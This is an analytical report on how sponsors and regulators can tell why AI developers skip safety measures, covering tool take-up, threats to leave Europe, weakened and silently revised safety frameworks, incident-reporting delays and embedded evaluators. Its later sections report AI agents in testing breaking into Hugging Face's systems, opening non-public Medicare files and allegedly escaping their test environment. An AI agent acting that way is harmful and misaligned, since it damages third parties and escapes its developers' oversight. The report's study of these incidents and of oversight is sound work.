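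Suppose testers at all eight of the foundation's developers know about the tool, and testers at six have run it on a practice model at the workshop. None has run it on an unreleased model. More publicity would not help, because everyone has heard of the tool, and a simpler installer might not help much either. The foundation should ask the testers at those six developers what happened when they got back to work.

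Sometimes the tool has reached the company but not the right team. Santos and Hani distinguish a country that lacks skills from one where skilled people can't get to the jobs that need them. Similarly, a research group may have a safety tool that the team preparing the release has never seen. The sponsor should therefore count only users who test models for release.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs a free badge scheme for software projects that follow good security practices. OpenSSF's *2022 Annual Report* lists more than 5,000 participating projects, of which more than 850 (about 17%) had passed. Most participants had therefore started but not finished, though some may have joined too recently to finish. To avoid this problem, a tool's sponsor should follow developers who received it in the same month and compare them after the same length of time.

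The last stage is the hardest to count, because a good model may pass its test and need no change. The sponsor should consider only the runs that found something worrying, and ask what the developer did next. Outside testing that finishes after staff have begun using a model, as happened at OpenAI, can still affect later decisions, but not the first use inside the company.

### Why downloads are a poor measure

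Sponsors like to report downloads because package registries publish them and the numbers are usually large. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* had to rely on download counts for Sigstore, which rose from tens of thousands to millions over time. The increase suggests growing interest, but it doesn't show how many people signed their software.

Automated systems account for much of the gap between downloads and use. Many companies rebuild their software dozens of times a day, and each rebuild may download every component again. If a developer's system downloads the foundation's tool at every rebuild, 50 times a day, it will produce 18,250 downloads a year, even if nobody ever runs a test. Another developer who downloads the tool once, copies it to an internal server and runs it before every release will add only one download.

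Other convenient numbers also measure an early step instead of use. OpenSSF reports over 8,000 enrolments in its free course on secure software, and in another scheme it sent out nearly 1,000 codes for free security keys. These figures don't show how many people finished the course or are using a key. Signatures are a better measure because somebody's system has to produce each one, but a few busy projects can account for a large number of them.

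For the cyber test, a useful figure is the number of developers that completed a run dated before their model's release. It will never exceed eight, so a board will find it less impressive than 18,250.

### Four other reasons a good tool may go unused

Before concluding that developers weren't held back by the lack of a tool, the sponsor should rule out four other explanations for low take-up, each easy to test. The more often useful tools go unused for these reasons, the less low take-up counts against the original diagnosis.

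The first explanation to check is that the developer already has a better in-house tool, because *Between Rigor and Reality* describes a preference for internal tools. The sponsor can ask when the developer last ran its own tool, then plant a fault in a practice model and see whether each tool finds it. If the in-house tool does, the developer doesn't need the free one. If the developer can't say when it last ran its tool, "we have our own" may be a polite refusal.

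Hassle is also easy to test, because the sponsor can remove most of it for one developer. An engineer from the foundation could spend two days installing the tool and connecting it to the company's systems. If the testers then run it before the next release, the sponsor's diagnosis was right but it delivered the tool badly. The sponsor shouldn't expect too much from such help, since staff in Michigan took on much of the paperwork and most households still didn't apply. The sponsor should also check that the offer was practical. *Invitation from the OpenSSF's Great MFA Distribution project* (Robinson, 2021) offered free security keys to the maintainers of one project on 9 December and asked for a reply by 20 December, so a volunteer who missed the deadline may just have been busy.

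A tool can also be easy to install and still not fit the work. It may test a chatbot when the developer is about to release an agent that runs code, or take four days when the release schedule allows one. To check the fit, the sponsor can ask a tester to run the tool on a model the company has already released and note which results would have been useful at the time. Specific complaints, such as "it can't follow the agent across two machines", suggest poor fit. But people can also find faults in a tool they never meant to use, so the sponsor should fix one of the reported problems and see whether they start using it.

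Confidentiality matters most for unreleased models, whose abilities are commercial secrets. A company may fear that an outside tool will send results back to the sponsor, or that a record of a dangerous result will surface in a lawsuit. The sponsor can offer a version that runs without an internet connection and reports only the date of a completed run. If developers begin to use that version, confidentiality was the obstacle. If they run the ordinary version on released models but won't run the offline one on unreleased models, they may be worried about having any record of the result, which no change to the software will fix.

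## Threats to leave, refusals to sign and weakened commitments

A developer can ignore a free safety tool without explaining why. Once a government or sponsor makes a safety measure compulsory, the developer has to comply, object or leave, and its choice can reveal something about its reasons for skipping safety measures.

Suppose the sponsor of the cyber-test course asks all six developers to complete the test before every release as a condition of staying in the scheme, and one threatens to quit if the condition stands. A developer that lacked only skill or software would have little reason to threaten to leave, since it could ask for more training or a later deadline. The threat therefore suggests that the developer is worried about the cost of testing or about falling behind competitors, and another course wouldn't reduce either problem.

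The sponsor can check whether a developer objects because it can't run the test by offering help, such as an engineer on loan and six more months. If that ends the objection, the developer really was unable to run the test. If it turns both down, inability is an unlikely cause. The sponsor should also ask which clause the developer would remove first, because it may accept the test and object only to who sees the results.

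If a developer objects to a condition but would accept it in a rule that bound all its rivals, the objection is more likely to come from fear of falling behind than from cost. This check is weaker if the rule covers only one region, since rivals elsewhere may escape it.

### Why a threat costs so little

The developer may also be bargaining. A firm gains by leaving a market only if complying costs more than the market is worth, but it loses almost nothing by threatening to leave in either case. In the invented example below, two developers earn the same profit in a market whose government has proposed a new safety rule.

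| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before the rule | €400m | €400m |
| Yearly cost of complying | €60m | €500m |
| Result of staying and complying | €340m profit | €100m loss |
| Better choice if the rule stands | Stay | Leave |
| Expected gain from a threat | €3m | €15m |

The last row assumes a 10% chance that a threat persuades the government to halve the cost of complying. Halving the cost would save A €30m and let B stay and earn €150m instead of leaving with nothing. Both developers therefore gain by threatening, although only B would actually leave. A sponsor who thought one developer in ten was like B should still think so after hearing the threat.

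A developer's third option is to ignore the rule and risk a fine. For breaches of the Act's transparency rules, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, more than A or B earns in the market.

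Even a bluff is evidence that the requirement costs the developer something. If complying cost only €100,000, the same threat would have an expected gain of €5,000, which is hardly worth the bad press. A threat therefore counts against ignorance as the main cause, but it is weak evidence of how large the cost is. A firm may also fight a cheap rule because it expects other governments to copy it.

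Costly acts are better at separating the two developers. Suppose each could back its threat by cancelling a data centre that it would need if it stayed. For A this would waste €40m, which is more than the €30m it could save in a year even if the government gave in at once. B expects to leave and has no use for the data centre anyway. (If the concession would last several years, the act has to cost A correspondingly more.) Other acts that make a threat credible include:

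- giving customers a date on which the service will end, and refusing to renew their contracts;
- keeping a flagship product out of the market while rivals sell theirs;
- moving local staff abroad;
- turning down a large contract because of the disputed term.

Anthropic did the last of these in 2026, although it was defending limits on the use of its models rather than resisting a safety rule. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary demanded that the company allow "any lawful use" of its tools. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The secretary then declared it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told the rest of the government to stop using its products. Anthropic probably won some customers by refusing, so the net cost is uncertain, but it took a risk that a bluffing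 company would normally avoid.

### What developers threatened and what they did

On 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the EU's draft AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports European commissioner Thierry Breton's reply that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May, Altman tweeted that the company had no plans to leave.

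The episode looks more like bargaining than a planned exit. Altman had told Reuters he had heard the draft would "get pulled back", and OpenAI took no costly step toward leaving. The Decoder (2023) wrote that the company never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. It also called Altman's remark about leaving a statement of the obvious, since a company that can't obey a law has to stop operating where it applies. Either way, the remark is weak evidence that the Act would have cost OpenAI more than the European market was worth.

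Meta refused on 18 July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, while OpenAI said it would sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that he said went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also shared the concerns of European companies that had asked for more time to comply.

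Refusing to sign has more serious consequences for a company than threatening to leave, because companies outside the Code can expect more inspections. But Meta was not leaving Europe, and the Act still applied to it. Its refusal shows that it disliked the Code's terms, but those terms also cover copyright and transparency, so the refusal doesn't show which safety measures Meta skips. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to request technical documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines, so it can check which safety measures a company takes, whether or not the company signed.

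Products that companies withheld are better evidence than what the companies said or signed. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examines 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The study was not formally peer reviewed. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian summary. Meta had the highest rate, at 26% in the EU. One of Anthropic's delays, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, lasted 71 days.

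The regulation concerned was mostly data protection law. Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act among the reasons companies most commonly cite for late European releases, but Figueiredo (2026) reports that the study found no strong evidence that the Act had caused delays. That may change, since the study ended before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. For now, a late release in Europe should not count as evidence that AI safety rules cost too much.

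Companies may also withhold products because they can't tell what would count as compliance. The UK's data protection law is similar to the EU's, yet companies held back fewer products there. The study attributes this to the EU enforcing its rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they apply to language models. If unclear rules are the cause, clearer guidance may help more than a subsidy or a weaker rule. A delay that ends soon after a regulator explains the rule would fit that diagnosis.

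Sponsors could also easily misread some of the resistance in 2026 as exit. In June, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, but The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* explains that a US government order forced it to. In April, xAI asked a court to block a Colorado law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and other services. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*, xAI said the law would make it alter its Grok model to reflect the state's views on diversity. A lawsuit costs more than an interview, but xAI sued to change the terms on which it operated in Colorado, not to leave. Its stated objection was also one of principle, which neither training nor a subsidy would remove.

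Leaving Europe would be a large sacrifice for the leading US companies. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* argues that they count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centres. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A company that finds this scrutiny intolerable now has an actual burden to escape, so its next actions will be more informative than its earlier statements about a draft.

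### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A developer can also weaken a voluntary commitment. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to set capability levels. The policy also implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied pause. It also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers into the recommendations.

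In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) compared the policy's results with what it had hoped for in 2023 and credited the policy with making safeguards a higher priority inside the company. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of safeguards for that level in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

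The plan for more advanced models worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a capability level would persuade other companies and governments to act together. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which wasn't enough to prove that they were dangerous, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. US politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest of RAND's security standards "currently not possible".

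If this account is right, the company skipped the affordable safeguards because they were a low priority, which the policy changed, and the expensive ones because of competition or sheer difficulty, which one company's promise could not remove. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic was explaining its own retreat, and blaming rivals is more flattering than saying that a safeguard would have cost too much.

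In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund criticise the change on several grounds. The pause commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they expect an admission of high risk in a published report to cause much less alarm. Other companies may follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without copying its new reports. Anthropic also still largely assesses its own work, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

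Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new version more favourably than they had at first. A footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not adopting similar ones, so the commitment was never unconditional, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next level, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise nobody will follow. Version 3.0 leaves existing safeguards in place and retreats only from future measures.

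The explanation that competition was to blame can be tested. Williams and Freund point out that if rivals are the problem, Anthropic should push for rules that bind everyone, and they judged in early 2026 that it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. In October, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block dangerous models. The explanation predicts this, although writing a letter takes little effort. The new policy allows a harder test because it commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the costs are comparable. If a rival introduces one and Anthropic doesn't follow, competition will look more like an excuse.

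According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause, and some of the four now make theirs depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel have significant concerns about that risk. The reviewers may therefore judge the retreat more harshly than others would, but anyone can check whether it happened by comparing the old and new pledges.

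### Changes that developers do not announce

Comparing the texts takes patience because there can be many versions. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. For *Silent Revision*, published in September, Zhu (2026) systematically compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers, collecting every retrievable public version and whatever each company had published to explain its revisions.

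Only seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered how a commitment binds the company, for example by changing its scope, its threshold, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a test result. For eight pairs, the developer had published an account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no such account.

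For each material change in those eight pairs, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. On the strict reading, a change is silent if they would not. On the lenient reading, it is silent only if the account never mentions that class of commitment. If a changelog described safeguard requirements only as "less prescriptive", the deletion of a specific requirement would be silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

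| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Traced material changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment | 75% (230 of 306) |
| Material changes that were silent, strict reading | 64% (252 of 392) |
| Material changes that were silent, lenient reading | 30% (118 of 392) |
| Weakenings that were silent, strict reading | 70% (130 of 187) |
| Strengthenings that were silent, strict reading | 52% (28 of 54) |

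The 75% leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all revisions weakened the frameworks. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of the total. After refusing to sign the EU Code, Meta added 57 commitments to its own framework in its 2026 revision, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. Zhu's count doesn't measure how much each commitment matters, so a promise to publish a summary counts the same as a promise to halt a release.

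Some individual changes reveal more than the totals. Google DeepMind's definition of one threshold for models that speed up AI research had included the example of a doubling from 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access, but its next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this change.

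Anthropic explained its retreat in version 3.0 at length, but much of it was still hard to find. Of the 86 material changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its account never identified the removal. The company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

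Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. In a large organisation, the people who write the changelog may not know about every change, but that doesn't explain why they would leave out weakenings more often. Decoupling does explain it, because an organisation that displays its policy to outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs, and a test that treats the changes as independent gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce an overall difference that large. But changes within one revision are not independent, and Zhu does not infer any motive. The writers may simply be enthusiastic about new commitments they helped to create.

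The coding is the study's main weakness. Zhu was the only human coder and made the final decisions with a hypothesis in mind. Anthropic, whose documents were part of the study, also made the Claude models that helped with the first round of coding and did all the later checks. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which commitments had weakened, but matched less well on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. In that sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% by their coding, compared with 58% by Zhu's. The recoding supported the direction of the findings, but the exact percentages are less certain.

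The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, 49% were silent. Eight pairs are too few to compare companies with much confidence, and no similar study of other industries shows whether these rates are unusually high.

### A duty to give reasons

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers that materially modify their framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If developers had kept quiet only because nobody required an explanation, silence should have become less common. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% in the three accounted revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, and it may not have covered every company in the second group, but the figures show no sign of improvement.

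The law requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because someone checking a company's promises first needs to know what changed. A developer can honestly explain at length why the industry needs more flexible commitments without listing the ones it has loosened. The EU Code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a general description can satisfy that too. Zhu would require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text.

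A redline meets most of this need. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading. A longer explanation seems to help less than a more detailed list. Across the eight pairs, the share of changes omitted correlated at −0.58 with the number of separate items in the account and at −0.24 with its length in words, though eight pairs are too few to estimate either figure precisely.

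Better lists would make weakened commitments easier to see, but they would not remove the reason for weakening them. A developer that drops an expensive safeguard because of competition would still drop it, and would record the change in its changelog. A sponsor should therefore expect a duty to list changes to reduce the number that go undisclosed, and should not count the duty as a failure if developers continue to weaken their commitments.

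### When a weaker promise reflects learning

Companies wrote the early frameworks with little experience of following them, and a framework that never changed would also be worrying. Williams and Freund think it is good that Anthropic keeps revising its policy, because they doubt that current frameworks will suit more capable models. A developer may discover that a test measures the wrong thing, or that one safeguard makes another unnecessary.

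Comparing how much a developer has weakened and strengthened its commitments can't settle whether it has learned or retreated. If the developer promised too much in the first versions, learning alone would make later versions weaker. The circumstances of a particular change are more useful evidence.

| What to check | Suggests learning | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The developer publishes the results that showed a commitment was mistaken | It cites rivals, politics or its release schedule |
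| What replaces the commitment | Another safeguard against the same danger | A goal with no deadline, or nothing |
| The timing | Soon after new evidence | Shortly before the commitment would have delayed a release |
| Which commitments change | Cheap and expensive ones alike | Mainly the expensive ones |
| The announcement | It lists what the developer loosened | It lists only what the developer added |

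Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is mixed evidence. The company described real difficulties with its biology tests, which suggests that it had learned something about fixed capability levels. But it dropped the implied pause largely because competitors might not pause, and a better test would not have changed that. The new risk reports partly make up for the loss by giving outsiders more information about danger, but they don't stop a release. Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher levels, so the timing doesn't show whether it was correcting an unworkable promise or abandoning a burdensome one while that was still convenient.

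Without further explanation, Google DeepMind's missing numerical threshold is harder to defend as a result of the company learning more. The company may have found that a doubling was the wrong threshold, but then it could have published a better figure or said why none was possible. Without a number, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

The sponsor of the cyber-test scheme can prepare for retreats by asking each of the six developers, when it joins, to write down what would make it drop the test and what would make it start again. Suppose a developer writes that it would stop if the test missed three planted faults in a row, and later stops for that reason. It has probably found a weakness in the test, and a better test might bring it back. If it stops in the week a rival announces a new model, while the test is still catching the faults, a better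 test is unlikely to help.

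## How soon each signal arrives and who sees it first

The sponsor of the cyber-test scheme may learn within a day that a developer has dropped the test, or may not find out until someone publishes an annual report. The delay depends on how often the developer releases models and whether the first people to notice have a reason to keep quiet.

In the table below, each "documented" figure comes from only one or two dated cases, so it may not be typical. The estimates are based on how often companies release models, set budgets and report to funders.

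| Signal | Delay | What sets the delay | Who sees it first, and what they gain from silence | Who sees it later, and what they gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without action | 3 to 6 months inside the company (estimate); 17 months to 2 years in public (documented) | The next release and budget; for outsiders, the next study or index | Testers and release managers, who avoid a quarrel with their bosses | Index makers, who want companies to answer their surveys; funders, whose project still looks successful |
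| More documents, flat incident rate | About 6 months from test logs, over a year from incident counts (estimates); two incidents in 2026 took 3 days and about 14 weeks to become public (documented) | The number of releases and incidents; reporting laws | The developer's security staff or the victim, who avoid blame and bad press | Regulators, whose law still appears to work |
| Unused free tool | 1 to 3 months with usage records, a year without them (estimates) | The release cycle; the funder's reporting round | Testers, who avoid seeming ungrateful; the tool's maintainers, who want another grant | Funders, who avoid admitting that they backed the wrong project |
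| Threat to leave | Arrives while a rule is still a draft, and OpenAI withdrew its 2023 threat after 2 days (documented); months or years to see whether a company really leaves (estimate) | The legislative calendar | The company's policy staff, who want the threat heard but gain by hiding the true cost; officials, who can make concessions quietly | Rivals and customers, who gain little |

A developer that threatens to leave wants people to know. Much of the evidence for the other three signals is something that didn't happen, such as a test nobody ran, and nobody has to announce that. A sponsor who just waits for news will therefore hear mostly threats, which are easy to make.

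### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face told the public about it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates OpenAI's public announcement to 21 July.

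An earlier incident took much longer to surface. During an internal test in June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct much of what happened next.

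| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | By 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 10 September | 84 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 89 |
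| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | About 93 |
| The prime minister tells the public | Late September | About 98 |

OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 55 of the 84 days before the email. It found the breach while reviewing past training and test runs, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that this review followed the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed its own break-in, OpenAI might have found the Australian breach much later or not at all. Services Australia appears to have learned of it only from the email.

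OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first is reasonable when a company has billions of runs to search and some alarms will be false. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. He said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, and that its review of agents' tests would go back to November 2025. OpenAI had already apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

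The way OpenAI publishes incidents adds another delay. On 16 September it released six reports of models behaving in unintended ways, but the Australian case was not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". This is reasonable because describing a weakness before the victim has fixed it could help other attackers, but it means incidents that harm outsiders are likely to appear in the public record last.

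OpenAI doesn't seem to have recognised either break-in while it was happening. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. If the allegation, which is still unproven, is true, staff or monitoring systems had the evidence early and nobody acted on it, so quicker reporting to the government would not have been enough.

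The Australian case also shows that counting only the break-ins victims discover themselves misses the quiet ones. A developer's own count of incidents, by contrast, will rise when it searches its old records, even if its models have become safer. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and that number may partly reflect how hard the company looked.

### Why recent months look safer than they were

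Late discovery can also make break-ins seem to be falling when they aren't. Suppose AI agents cause 20 break-ins every month, and people discover 40% of them within one month, 70% within three months and 90% within six. A sponsor who looks at the records today will see 18 break-ins from six months ago, 14 from three months ago and 8 from last month, which looks like a fall of more than half.

If F(t) is the share of incidents that people usually identify within t months, and n is the number identified so far, a better estimate of the true number is

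N = n / F(t)

For last month, that gives 8 / 0.4 = 20. The sponsor can estimate F(t) from older incidents if the records show when each one happened and when someone found it. A simpler method is to compare every month at the same age, for instance by counting only incidents found within 90 days of happening. Both methods fail if the search effort changes, as it did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so the sponsor should also record when each developer began or widened a search.

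### What the reporting deadlines let people see

A legal deadline usually starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it can't shorten the time before discovery. If OpenAI had been under a 15-day deadline in the Medicare case, notice would have been due by 27 August, and the total delay would have fallen from 84 days to 70. A 24-hour deadline would have reduced it to 56.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for the developer | What the public can see |
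|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Safety frameworks and pre-release transparency reports, but not the incident reports; the state is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, not to the public |
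| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Published safety documents, with yearly reports from a state office |

The California deadlines come from the summary in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU Code allows two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and fifteen for other serious harms. These are only outlines, and New York amended its act after passing it, so a sponsor should read the current texts before relying on a date. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Its deadline may differ from California's, so the sponsor should check the statute.

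How a law defines an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to require a report under SB 53. The law covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An agent can break into another company without any of these happening. Someone who saw few SB 53 reports in 2026 could therefore wrongly conclude that California's frontier models had caused little trouble.

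SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This could give officials an earlier view of testing inside a company than a published framework does. But the developer writes the summary, and outsiders such as funders don't see it.

The rules may change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Unlike a reporting deadline, such monitoring would address the 55 days before discovery. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its own urgent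 review, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting within set times.

### Structural secrecy

Long delays can occur even when no one hides the bad news. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how an organisation can still fail to learn what its own members know. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' concerns about seals in its booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

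Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Part of her explanation was structural secrecy, the way an organisation's division of labour, procedures and paperwork stop people from learning or understanding what others know. Specialists knew the history of the damaged seals in detail, but people condensed it as it moved up through NASA's reviews, and the problem came to look like a risk that experts had already examined and accepted. Safety overseers also depended on the engineering organisation for much of their information.

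Much of the Medicare delay fits this pattern. OpenAI's records contained evidence of the breach from June, but they covered billions of runs and nobody had looked at the right one. The company then emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs. A minister said the mailbox attracted hoaxes and staff checked it only once a day. After staff read the email, the news took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. None of this required concealment, but structural secrecy is a weaker explanation for the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, because by then somebody at the company knew.

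The same process can make an executive's agreement misleading. A chief executive who says that every model goes through the cyber test may believe it, because the reports executives see list a testing policy but omit abandoned tests. The sponsor can check by asking a tester, the head of testing and an executive how many of the last five releases had a completed test. If they answer one, three and five, information is being lost before it reaches the executive, and showing the executive the test log may help. If all three answer one, the executive already knows, and more information is unlikely to change anything.

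### Embedded evaluators since the September pledges

Outside testers usually receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are meant to see both kinds of problem sooner.

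In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November.

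| Evaluator | Company | Main task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Examine the company's safety practices | Anthropic pays, and the two companies already run a joint business group |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine safeguards | Six people for four months; two public reports |
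| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | A six-week pilot on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inside of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The table draws partly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Apollo began when it announced the pilot, its four months would end in mid-March 2027, about six months after Altman's pledge but well before most incident counts could show a change.

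These evaluators can see some of the signals earlier than other outsiders. METR's access to training and monitoring records at OpenAI could reveal misbehaviour that never reached the press. Reviewers of a company's own tests can also find out whether those tests would catch a real fault, which outsiders can't learn from a published framework. But the evaluators mainly assess models and safeguards, so they may not learn why a team skipped a safety measure.

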